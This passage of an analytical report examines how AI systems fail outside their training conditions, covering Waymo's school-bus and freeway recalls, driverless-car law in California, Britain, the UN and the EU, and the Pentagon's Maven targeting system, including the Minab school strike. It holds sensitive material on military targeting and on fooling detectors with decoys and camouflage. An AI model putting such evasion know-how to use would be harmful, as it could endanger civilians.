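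Waymo's August 2025 release introduced a fault in how its cars behaved around school buses, and its June 2026 fix for closed lanes did not fully solve the problem. The cars' difficulty with lane markings and cones may predate both changes. In 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into how Waymo's cars detect and respond to traffic control devices, such as signs, cones and lane markings, and into their collisions with stationary objects.

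The 24 freeway entries in the table probably represent far fewer separate problems. All 13 entries in April and May happened on three dates, because the cars share their software. This makes it hard to judge a fix by the number of entries. If roadworks crews had placed their cones slightly differently on 18 May, that day's count might have been zero or twenty.

It is better to count the dates. There were three in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May. To be 95% confident that a fix had reduced this rate by nine-tenths, Waymo would have had to drive for

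3 ÷ (0.1 × 3 ÷ 38 days) = 380 days

without another entry. This is the same rule that gave 900 chores without a failure for a household robot. The estimate is rough, because it assumes the same amount of freeway driving per day, and Waymo restricted that driving for part of the 38 days.

The cases in the November recall begin on 1 October, 14 weeks after Waymo returned to freeways. Even if no car entered a closed lane in those 14 weeks, that would show only that the rate of entries had fallen by at least about 60%. The later entries therefore do not prove that the June fix had no effect. The recalled fleet had also grown by 16%, and the new recall includes cars with a newer generation of the driving system. Waymo has not published how far its cars drove on freeways or how many closures they passed correctly, so outsiders cannot calculate a failure rate for either period.

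The evidence on school buses is also hard to interpret, partly because NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents it has identified confidential. On 6 November 2026 the agency opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo cars to find out whether the school-bus fix was adequate and what caused the incidents after it. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports from the filing that "a majority" of the incidents the agency had identified came after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the fix.

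If "a majority" of the incidents came after the fix, the fix may have partly worked or failed. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete, and about 50 more weeks passed before the new inquiry. If 51% of the incidents happened in those 50 weeks, the weekly rate fell by about 80%. It rose only if that share was above about 85%. But if all the later incidents happened in the 15 weeks between the fix and the beginning of March, a share above about 63% would mean that the weekly rate rose during those weeks. School holidays and the growth of the fleet complicate the comparison further.

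Some of the later incidents may also be unrelated to the original fault. In Austin on 12 January, the car stopped and waited until a person told it, in effect, that it could go. Changing how the software ranks blocking a bus would not have prevented that. Parents can reasonably treat every passed bus alike, but engineers need to know whether the original fault has returned or a new one has appeared. NHTSA's inquiry into the causes could determine which.

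Waymo can lower its failure rate at once by shrinking the ODD. Its cars cannot enter a closed freeway lane if they never use freeways. But this makes the service less useful and gives the software no new experience of the conditions it handled badly, though Waymo could still gather that experience in simulation or, where the rules allow, with human drivers at the wheel. Lowering the rate while expanding is harder. According to Claims Journal, reports in October said that Waymo planned to increase its fleet fivefold, to 20,000 cars. With the same mileage per car, the failure rate per mile would have to fall by four-fifths just to keep the number of failures constant.

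### Waymo's reply

Waymo told reporters that it has made significant improvements around school buses and has "received no citations since March". This may be encouraging, particularly as the fleet has grown, but citations can fall faster than incidents because each citation requires a camera or a witness and a decision to issue it. The period also includes the summer holidays, when fewer school buses run.

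Waymo described its two November recalls as "standard steps" in refining its technology as it takes on more complex driving. In a June statement quoted in *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall*, it had called freeway construction zones "an area of improvement". The school-bus case gives this account some support, since Waymo's own monitoring recorded the first event and every car had new software eight weeks later.

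Waymo also stresses that the autumn's closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries, and that its cars can still detect and avoid pedestrians while passing a school bus. The number of harmless incidents is weak evidence of safety by itself. If each illegal pass had a 22% chance of causing a collision, there would be about a 5% chance that all 12 cited passes ended without one. The real risk is almost certainly much lower, because the cars do brake for people they detect. But the case for safety then depends on how well they detect a child who steps out from behind a bus, rather than on the 12 passes.

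Waymo says its cars have far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The crash record supports this for city streets, but it doesn't show how the cars behave around road workers on a freeway, which is the evidence California's order requires. Collecting that evidence from ordinary driving could take more than a year on the calculation above, and the order bars Waymo's driverless cars from the freeways where they would collect it. Most of it will therefore have to come from simulation, closed tracks or driving outside California, and the DMV will have to judge how closely those conditions match a lane closed by cones on Route 101 at night.

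## Safety law for driverless cars and high-risk AI

A regulator needs a standard for deciding whether a driverless car may return to the freeway. The standard cannot list every situation and the correct response to it, because nobody can write such a list for an open environment. Lawmakers faced this problem long before computers and usually dealt with it by writing general rules and trusting people to apply them sensibly, but a driverless car has no human driver to do that.

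### Vehicles in the park and solid lines on the road

In a 1958 article, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly covers an ordinary car, but may or may not cover bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart's critic Lon Fuller added the example of a working army truck that local patriots want to put on a pedestal as a war memorial. An image classifier could correctly label the truck a vehicle, but the label wouldn't settle whether the truck is allowed, because that depends on the rule's purpose.

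Hart later called this feature of rules "open texture" and gave two reasons for it. Lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, and they have not decided how to weigh their aims in cases they never imagined. Someone who bans vehicles to keep a park quiet may never have asked whether quiet matters more than a child's pleasure in an electric toy car. More varied training data can help a learned system handle unforeseen facts, but the data cannot include a decision that nobody has made. The system might predict what a court would decide, as lawyers do, but the court could still decide otherwise.

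Many traffic rules have exceptions. Britain's Highway Code forbids drivers to cross double white lines when the nearer line is solid. But if it is necessary and the road is clear, a driver may cross, for example, to pass a stationary vehicle, or to overtake a bicycle, a horse or a road maintenance vehicle moving at 10 miles per hour or less. The regulations behind the Code also excuse a driver who crosses because of circumstances outside their control, which probably covers a fallen tree.

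Applying these exceptions takes judgement, because the driver has to work out why a vehicle has stopped. Cars waiting at a red light are also stationary, but a driver should not cross the line to pass them. Waymo's software misjudged why school buses had stopped.

The law can leave such questions open for human drivers until a police officer or a court reviews a particular driver's decision. A company developing driving software has to answer many of them in advance, at least implicitly, and thousands of cars then act on the same answers.

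### California's permits

The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, part of a set of rules adopted in April 2026, requires a company seeking permission to deploy driverless cars to describe the conditions its cars are designed to drive in, called the operational design domain (ODD). The company must also certify that the cars are "incapable of operating in the autonomous mode" outside that domain.

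The domain can be very wide. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) describes one that the DMV approved in November 2025. It covers all road types, speed limits and hours, and all weather except widespread snow or ice on the road, within large areas of Northern and Southern California. School buses, floods and closed freeway lanes all fall within it. The boundary is also imprecise, since someone has to decide when snow is "widespread".

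Waymo needs approval to expand its operations, but it can narrow them from day to day without approval. Adding a type of road or a new area, or raising the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour, requires an amended application with an updated safety case and at least 25,000 more test miles. New driving software is not on the list of changes that require an amendment. Yet Waymo's August 2025 release created the school-bus fault on streets where its cars already drove, so a permit based mainly on outside conditions can fail to cover a shift caused by the software.

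A company must test ordinary cars for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and then for another 50,000 without one before its first deployment, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). These distances are too short to establish a crash rate. Waymo's comparison uses a human benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. At that benchmark, a system as safe as the average driver has an 83% chance of completing 50,000 miles without an injury crash, and a system five times as dangerous still has a 39% chance.

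Most of the proof therefore has to come from the safety case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's guide to similar international rules, defines a safety case as a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that a system is free from unreasonable risk. For example, a company might claim that its cars stop for deep water, argue that they can detect it in time, and support this with track tests and simulations. California requires the safety case to cover component failures, cybersecurity, "artificial intelligence safety" and the company's operations. It must also cover the safety of the intended function, which concerns harm from a system that works as designed but whose design is inadequate, such as a car that detects a flood but only slows down.

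The DMV grants the permit if it is satisfied that the system poses no "unreasonable risk of accident, death, injury, or exacerbating injury". Article 3.8 sets no numerical limit for this risk. The company must also certify that it designed the system to obey all applicable traffic laws, "except when necessary to enhance the safety" of its passengers or other road users. This exception would let a car cross a solid line to avoid a falling cyclist. It is less clear that the car could cross the line to pass a parked van, because waiting may be perfectly safe. Unless the traffic code has its own exception, the car may have to wait.

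Once its cars are in service, the company must give the DMV its federal crash reports and a copy of each recall report on the day it is filed. Every quarter, it must report the miles its cars drove and each time one got stuck in a traffic lane and needed a person to move it. The DMV can calculate crash rates from the mileage, but not how often cars fail when they encounter a school bus or lane closure, because the routine reports do not count the encounters they handled correctly.

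### A traffic violation with nobody at the wheel

In September 2025, police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo car that had made an illegal U-turn. They could not issue a ticket because California law required tickets for moving violations to go to a driver or operator (Rapid City Post, *California police pull over a self-driving Waymo for an illegal U-turn*, 2025).

Since 1 July 2026, an officer in California can instead issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer. The company must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it as urgent because the car's behaviour seemed dangerous. Under the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), a company that fails to do so can lose its permit. An official quoted in the Miami Herald said the manufacturer is "responsible for correcting the behavior".

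Unlike an ordinary ticket, the notice carries no fine under the statute, which is reproduced in Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 38752*. The company can contest the alleged violation, and the notice creates no presumption that the car is unsafe. California therefore treats a broken rule as information about a system's safety, which the DMV must weigh. This makes sense for a fleet because a small fine would matter little to a large company, while a pattern in the notices could reveal a fault in every car.

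The DMV also has more ways to respond than it used to. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains that under the 2018 rules the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit. When Cruise's cars were blocking emergency crews in August 2023, the DMV instead negotiated a voluntary 50% cut in the fleet. Now it can limit the size of a company's fleet, or the areas, hours, weather or types of road in which its cars drive. It can impose these limits immediately if it finds an "imminent hazard", which the Associated Press reported as the ground for November's ban on Waymo's freeway driving. The DMV can also immediately suspend recalled cars if a federal recall of their driving software is open.

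A second agency, the California Public Utilities Commission, licenses the taxi service. In 2026 San Diego's transit operator protested against Waymo's expansion there, partly because stalled cars might block its buses and trolleys. The Commission's staff replied in *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) that the DMV is responsible for safe operation on public roads. They approved the expansion in August after reviewing Waymo's plan for protecting passengers, which covers matters such as hostile strangers and unaccompanied children.

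### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 takes its main standard from the law on human drivers, under which a person commits the offence of careless driving by falling below the standard expected of a competent and careful driver. The Act requires the government to publish safety principles meant to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is a higher standard than the one in Waymo's crash comparison, which uses the average driver.

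The principles must also aim to make Britain's roads safer overall than they would be without these vehicles. Vehicles that each drive as well as a careful person could still fail this requirement if they added enough traffic or mostly replaced train journeys.

Before authorising a vehicle, the government must find that it can drive itself safely and legally. A vehicle meets the legal part of this test if it has an "acceptably low risk" of committing a traffic infraction. The Act therefore allows for a vehicle sometimes breaking a rule, as human drivers do, and leaves officials to decide how much risk is acceptable. They will have to consider how serious infractions are as well as how often they occur, because passing a school bus while children are boarding is more serious than stopping briefly in a loading bay.

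Each authorised vehicle must have a company, usually its manufacturer or software developer, that is responsible for how it drives. If the vehicle has no human driver on standby, a licensed operator also has duties. When an authorised vehicle commits an infraction, the government can order changes, impose fines, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. A person who sits in the driver's seat while the vehicle drives itself is generally immune from prosecution for its driving. Under an earlier law, people hurt in a crash can claim from the vehicle's insurer without proving a fault in the software. The insurer can try to recover the money from whoever was responsible.

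After authorisation, the government must monitor how well the vehicles meet the safety principles and publish its findings. Special inspectors can investigate incidents to learn their causes, much as air accident investigators do. A company that hides or falsifies safety information commits a crime. As of June 2025, the government planned to allow small pilot schemes carrying passengers from spring 2026 and to have the full system working in the second half of 2027.

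### The United Nations regulation

Carmakers sell the same models in many countries and would like to prove their safety only once. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum on vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for driverless systems on 24 June 2026. UN News (2026) expected it to take effect in about a month. But a United Nations notice (2026) shows that the UN received the draft on 28 July and that member countries have six months from notification to object. The regulation is therefore not yet in force in December 2026, and it will fail if more than a fifth of those countries object.

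A parallel text is for countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* gives its central principle: a system must be free from unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver".

Older vehicle regulations mostly prescribe tests with a pass mark, such as a maximum stopping distance. This works for brakes because the physics of braking is much the same on every road. A learned system could pass any fixed set of tests and still fail elsewhere, as KataGo did when it learned to handle only the ring attacks it had seen. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the new regulation relies less on such tests than on requiring manufacturers to have a safety case, a management system for finding and handling risks, and a process for monitoring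 their vehicles on the road and reporting what they find. The cars must also record safety data that authorities can inspect.

The regulation gives manufacturers considerable freedom in how they compare a driverless car with a human driver. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposed clarification that treats the competent and careful driver as a general concept. Each manufacturer would explain how it applies the concept and allows for national differences, and no method would count as better than the others. One company could compare crash rates, and another could simulate an attentive driver's reactions. This avoids fixing today's methods in law, but two authorities could reach different conclusions about the same car if one of them finds the manufacturer's comparison unconvincing.

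The manufacturer is accountable to the authority that approved the vehicle. Each country's own law, not the regulation, determines who pays a traffic fine or compensates an injured person.

### The EU's duties on data and robustness

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers far more than vehicles. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include some that manage road traffic and, in the Act as adopted, much medical software. Three of its articles deal directly with generalisation.

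Article 9 requires a developer to identify and reduce risks throughout a system's life, under its intended use and foreseeable misuse. The developer must test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", and the remaining risk must be acceptable. Setting these beforehand stops the developer from choosing a measure after seeing which ones the system passes.

Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative", and as complete and free of errors as possible for the intended purpose. The data must also take account of the "specific geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" of use. A company that trained a pneumonia detector only on American X-rays would have to consider whether the patients, machines and disease rates differ in a Polish hospital.

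This duty directly addresses distribution shift, but a model can still learn a shortcut from data that match the setting of use. In Zech and colleagues' X-ray study, a detector trained on data from two hospital sources learned to use the hospital as a cue. Those data would still have been highly representative if the same two sources had been the intended setting.

Article 15 covers part of this gap. A high-risk system must have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and perform consistently throughout its life. It must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. If the X-ray detector's accuracy collapsed when a hospital bought new machines, its developer would struggle to show that the detector met this standard, even if the original data were representative. The wording still leaves a lot to judgement, because no system is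 resilient to every change and more testing is always possible.

Before selling a high-risk system, the developer must document how the system meets these duties and complete a formal assessment, which an outside body must carry out in some cases. After the sale, the developer must monitor the system and report serious incidents. A developer that breaches these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Organisations that use the system also have duties, such as supplying suitable data when they control the input.

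The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. The EU has since moved to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists by name, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

Articles 9, 10 and 15 of the Act do not apply directly to driverless cars, which are regulated under vehicle law, but the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. Existing European Union rules on approving automated driving systems already require manufacturers to document that a system is "free of unreasonable safety risks" in the relevant scenarios and over its lifetime. The Act also excludes AI used only for military purposes, which is covered by separate law.

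### One car, three verdicts

These laws draw on three tests. The first, average safety, measures how much harm a system causes over all its driving. The second, rule compliance, considers whether the system obeyed the law on a particular occasion, or how often it does. The third compares the system with a careful and competent person. California combines a judgement about overall risk with a duty to design the system to comply with the law, the UN regulation emphasises the comparison with a person, and Britain uses all three. The AI Act has no human benchmark, and its thresholds for acceptable risk come closest to average safety.

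The tests can give different results for the same car. Parking is one source of violations, and San Francisco can ticket a car for it even when the car has no driver. Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026) counts 8,309 parking tickets for Waymo between January 2025 and 19 July 2026.

| Record or event | Average safety | Rule compliance | Careful and competent driver |
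|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers | Pass | Not measured | Probable pass |
| A Waymo passing a loading school bus in Austin | Almost no effect | Fail | Fail |
| Waymo's 8,309 parking tickets | Almost no effect | Fail | Depends on the circumstances |
| A car crossing a solid line to pass a fallen tree on a clear road | Almost no effect | Depends on the exceptions | Pass |

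The "probable pass" depends on how much safer careful drivers are than average ones. Waymo's injury crash rate is about 18% of the human benchmark, so its cars would fail only if careful and competent drivers crashed less than about 18% as often as drivers in general. Nobody has measured how often careful and competent drivers crash, but that would be a very large difference.

A software update can also improve average safety while making the cars break a traffic law more often. Suppose an update would have prevented 10% of Waymo's 182 injury crashes, or about 18, but doubled the number of illegal school-bus passes. If average safety is the test, the company should install it at once. A regulator concerned with rule compliance would block it, and parents near a school might agree with the regulator. The best response is probably to fix the bus problem before release, but if the fix takes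 six months, someone has to decide what the cars should do until then.

The comparison with a person is ambiguous because it can apply to a whole driving record or to a single decision. In Austin, five human drivers passed the same school bus as Waymo's car, so the car might look ordinary if the standard were what people actually do. But a careful and competent driver would have waited, so the other drivers' behaviour is no defence under the British or UN standard. If the whole record were judged, a car that failed at school buses could still meet the standard by doing well enough elsewhere.

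The result also depends on when the comparison begins. After the Santa Monica crash, in which its car hit a child at under 6 miles per hour, Waymo calculated that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles per hour. This assumes that the human driver would also have been doing 17 miles per hour when the child appeared, but a careful driver might already have slowed down.

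A model in an older UN regulation, for automated lane-keeping on motorways, can illustrate the difference. In the model, an attentive driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive a risk and another 0.75 seconds to react. The brakes then take 0.6 seconds to reach full deceleration of about 7.6 metres per second squared. This driver needs about 15 metres to stop from 17 miles per hour, and about 8 metres from 10 miles per hour. If a child ran out 10 metres ahead, the driver doing 17 would hit the child and the driver doing 10 would stop in time. A car that braked faster than the first driver would do well in a comparison that starts when the child appears, but could do badly in one that starts at the beginning of the street, because it had not slowed down like the second driver.

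## The Maven targeting system in Somalia, Syria and Iran

The US military uses software called Maven to find and choose targets. It releases no records for Maven like the mileage and crash reports that let outsiders compare Waymo's cars with human drivers. Public knowledge of Maven comes mostly from journalists, a 2026 book by Katrina Manson of Bloomberg, a few official statements and Airwars, a British group that records reports of civilian harm.

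### Two systems called Maven

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 with Google as an early partner. Democracy Now! reports that Google pulled out in 2018 after more than 3,000 of its workers signed a letter opposing the project, and that the data company Palantir took over. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes Maven as having two main parts.

Part of Maven is image recognition, for which the Pentagon and several contractors trained detectors on large amounts of drone video and on images from satellites and other sensors. A detector typically draws a box around each object it finds, with a label and a score, such as "truck, 0.8". Operators see only the boxes that score above some threshold. If they lower the threshold, they see more of the real trucks, but also more boulders mislabelled as trucks.

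The other part, Palantir's Maven Smart System, combines feeds from drones, radar, satellites and text on one screen. It is a decision-support system, meaning it gathers, ranks or recommends while a person formally decides. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that the Pentagon used it in the 2026 war against Iran to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons to attack them with. By then the US version also used Claude, Anthropic's language model.

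The two parts fail in different ways. A detector might label a school bus as a missile launcher, and more varied training data might prevent similar mistakes. The decision-support system can process all its data correctly and still recommend a school as a target if a database lists the school as a naval base. Fixing that error means correcting the database. News reports often call both parts "Maven" or "AI", so a report that Maven helped with a strike may not make clear which part was involved.

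### Detectors in unfamiliar terrain

Maven's first detectors learned from thousands of hours of drone footage of Somalia. In December 2017 the military began using Maven at an airbase there, and also in Iraq and Syria, where the landscape, buildings and vehicles differ. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), citing Manson's book, reports that the first generation of models had a detection accuracy below 30%, and at times below 10%, in new terrain with uncertain conditions.

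The accuracy figure from Manson's book could mean either the share of real targets that the detector found or the share of its marks that were right. Suppose a drone films 100 trucks and the detector marks 60 objects, of which 30 really are trucks. It has found 30% of the trucks, and 50% of its marks are right. The 70 missed trucks make the detector less useful, but the 30 wrong marks could get someone killed if nobody checks them.

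Bloomberg reported in February 2024 that soldiers in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank about 84% of the time, while Maven was correct about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. The drop in snow is a plain case of covariate shift, so the usual remedy would be to add pictures of tanks in snow to the training data. Current detectors may do much better than either generation described here.

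A detector that is less accurate than human analysts can still find more targets, because it can scan all the footage. If analysts have time to watch only a tenth of the footage, then with 84% accuracy they will find about 8 of every 100 tanks in the whole set. A detector that scans everything with 60% accuracy will find 60. This is a good reason for an army to want one, provided people check what it finds.

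### Opponents who change the picture

Unlike snow, which hides tanks only by accident, an opponent who knows that drones are looking for tanks will try to hide them and will change methods when one stops working. The program that beat KataGo similarly steered games towards the ring-shaped groups that KataGo misjudged.

A net thrown over a tank changes how it looks, but a detector can learn to recognise tanks under nets. Decoys are harder to deal with. If an army with 100 tanks puts out 200 convincing inflatable ones, a detector may recognise the shape of a tank perfectly, but only one in three of the objects it identifies as tanks will be real. Fighters who travel in ordinary cars may look no different from civilians. If so, training the detector on more pictures of cars won't help, and the military needs other evidence, such as where the car came from.

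In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre describes a test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Engineers spent several days training a system to detect approaching people by having US Marines walk around in front of it. Eight Marines then tried to reach it undetected, and all succeeded. Two somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed up as a fir tree. They could do this without knowing anything about the software, by moving in ways that its training data probably didn't include.

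A human guard would probably have noticed a cardboard box crossing a field. People also fall for camouflage and decoys, but a guard who has been fooled can warn the others the same day. Like KataGo, a detector repeats its mistakes until engineers retrain it, and the engineers may never find out that a strike hit a distant decoy.

### Strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

In November 2026 Airwars published a study of whether civilian harm in Somalia changed after Maven arrived. It compared the two years before December 2017 with the two years after, counting strikes that local or other sources attributed to US forces. Bot Mutiny reports the study's figures.

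| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Share of strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

The minimum number of civilian deaths more than tripled, from 25 to 79, mainly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 25 deaths in 64 strikes, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and a higher average toll per strike accounts for the other 19. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from about 9 of 64 to about 31 of 153, but chance alone would produce a gap this large about a quarter of the time.

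Maven was meant to find more targets faster, so one would expect more strikes if it worked as intended. But shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened the rules that had required commanders there to be nearly certain that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased both strikes and deaths even without Maven.

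A before-and-after comparison cannot separate these causes. Researchers would need a country where the rules changed in the same way but Maven was not used, or a list of the strikes that used it. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and according to the study itself, this makes it almost impossible to draw significant conclusions about AI's part in civilian harm.

Airwars correctly concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm, but its study could not have detected a reduction. If deaths per strike would have tripled under looser rules without Maven, the actual increase of about a third would mean that Maven reduced harm. When asked about the study, Palantir called Maven's technology "critical" to protecting civilians in war, but Bot Mutiny's account of its reply includes no data.

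The number of strikes and deaths is also in dispute. Several armed forces operate in Somalia, so New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that official Somali references to international partners may not mean US forces were involved. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* put the civilian toll of declared or likely US actions since 2007 at 91 to 167. The new study's minimum for four of those years is 104, so it appears to count more broadly. The US military's Africa Command gave a far lower figure in 2020, maintaining that hundreds of strikes and raids over more than a decade had caused only two civilian casualties (The Intercept, 2020). The command had tracked seven reports of strikes in the first half of 2019 that allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians, but it acknowledged none of them.

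The detectors had been trained on footage from Somalia, so it should have been one of the easier places for them to work. Even a well-controlled result from there would therefore show little about how well they work in new places.

### A vehicle near Barisha

One night in October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most US surveillance was focused on the compound, but Shabibi (2026) reports in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack.

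A survivor named Barakat told the broadcaster NPR that he and two friends had finished work at an olive press and were driving home. The attack killed both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand. The US military rejected his claim of harm. It opened a second review after NPR investigated, but has never released the results.

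If Barakat's account is right, the strike killed civilians even though Maven correctly detected a vehicle. The error was the decision that the people inside were a threat, and the published accounts do not attribute that decision to Maven.

Better detection can even increase the number of such errors. Suppose observers near a raid notice 20 vehicles, of which 4 carry fighters, and a detector raises this to 40 vehicles, of which 5 carry fighters. If a commander mistakes one civilian vehicle in ten for a hostile one, the expected number of wrongful attacks rises from 1.6 to 3.5. The detector has found one more group of fighters, but it has also exposed 19 more civilian vehicles to the commander's judgement. (These numbers are invented, and nobody has published real ones.)

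A later case shows how hard it is to establish Maven's part in a particular death. In February 2024 the US struck sites in Iraq, and Central Command's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said that computer vision had helped identify the targets. According to Airwars, the US military had never before said this publicly about individual strikes. The Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026) reports that Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, has since said it "did not know" about the use of AI in those strikes. Al-Rawi's death does not show that a detector mislabelled anything, because a strike on a correctly identified target can kill someone nearby. But if a command doesn't record which strikes used AI, it cannot learn whether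 AI makes mistakes more or less common.

### How a school stayed on a target list

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, US cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), and its building had once been part of the base.

| Date | At the site | In US records |
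|---|---|---|
| 2013 | School building and base share one compound | An IRGC facility |
| By 2016 | A wall and separate entrances divide them | No change |
| 2017 | A play area is visible in satellite images | No change |
| 2019 | In use as a school | An analyst notes the changes, but not in the target database |
| 28 February 2026 | In use as a school | Still an IRGC facility |

The dates of the building work come from satellite images described in *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) and *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (a Washington Post report from March, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer). *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) adds that sports markings were visible years before the attack.

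The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that in 2019 the analyst flagged the changes in a digital intelligence tool with no link to the official target database. At least two intelligence databases have never had such a link. Analysts reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry.

That database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. An automated replacement is years behind schedule, and the US Government Accountability Office criticised long-standing faults in the system in 2020. Every target has an identification number and an agency that is supposed to keep its entry current. For the school, that agency was probably either the Defense Intelligence Agency or Central Command's intelligence staff. A person familiar with the process told the Post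 that the volume of targets could have overwhelmed the analysts.

The military had several chances to catch the error before the strike. The New Arab reports that three sources told CNN the military's target-development platform contained repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". The military also has an optional procedure, called target vetting, for checking the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it used this procedure. Three people familiar with vetting told the Post that older targets may not have been rechecked because of the speed and scale of the operation.

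Specialists in preventing civilian harm could have provided another check. A Pentagon programme begun in 2022 called for mapping the presence of civilians before an attack. The Trump administration ended it in 2025, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026). *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Central Command's own civilian-harm team shrank from ten people to one. Bloomberg found that such specialists did not assess the school site before the strike, and linked their absence partly to the staff cuts.

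### What Maven did on the first day

EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises what Bloomberg's September 2026 investigation reported about Maven. The investigation drew on people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. Bloomberg reported that military records still labelled the Minab site as an IRGC facility, and that the Maven Smart System recommended it among the sites to attack on the first day. It also reported that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. It did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack.

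Maven also cut the time needed to draw up a list of proposed targets from hours in earlier conflicts to minutes. US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). That is about 400 new targets a day after the first day. If comparing old and new satellite images of one site takes two hours, checking 400 sites a day would take 100 analysts working eight-hour shifts. Planners could have checked the school, since targets for the first day were chosen in advance, but the later pace left much less time for such checks.

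Staff were wrong to trust Maven's recommendations if they took them as fresh confirmation that a site was military. A recommendation adds little assurance if it comes from the same record as the target list. If 20 of the 1,000 targets on a list are wrong because their entries are out of date, three reviewers who each consult the same database will approve all 20, and so will a program that reads it. One reviewer who compares each site with a new image and catches 90% of the errors will miss two.

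Staff may have expected Maven to flag a record that conflicted with recent images, but published accounts of the investigation do not establish this. The expectation would have been reasonable, because Maven combines imagery, text and other intelligence on one screen. Central Command describes functions that flag such conflicts, but they date from after the strike.

Early reports suggested that Claude had selected the Minab school as a target. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* found that a chatbot apparently played no decisive part in the selection. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* cites New York Times reporting that the attack did not necessarily involve Maven's Claude-powered tools. The Post reported that Maven and Claude together sped up the campaign as a whole, which is compatible with both accounts.

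### An unpublished investigation

As of 26 November 2026, the Pentagon had not published the findings of its investigation, so the main American account comes from unnamed officials who spoke to reporters. According to Just Security, a preliminary inquiry in March found that US forces were likely responsible and blamed outdated target coding by the Defense Intelligence Agency. President Trump had suggested that Iran might have hit the school with a Tomahawk missile, but Iran has no Tomahawks. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, later testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack, though the military has not officially accepted responsibility.

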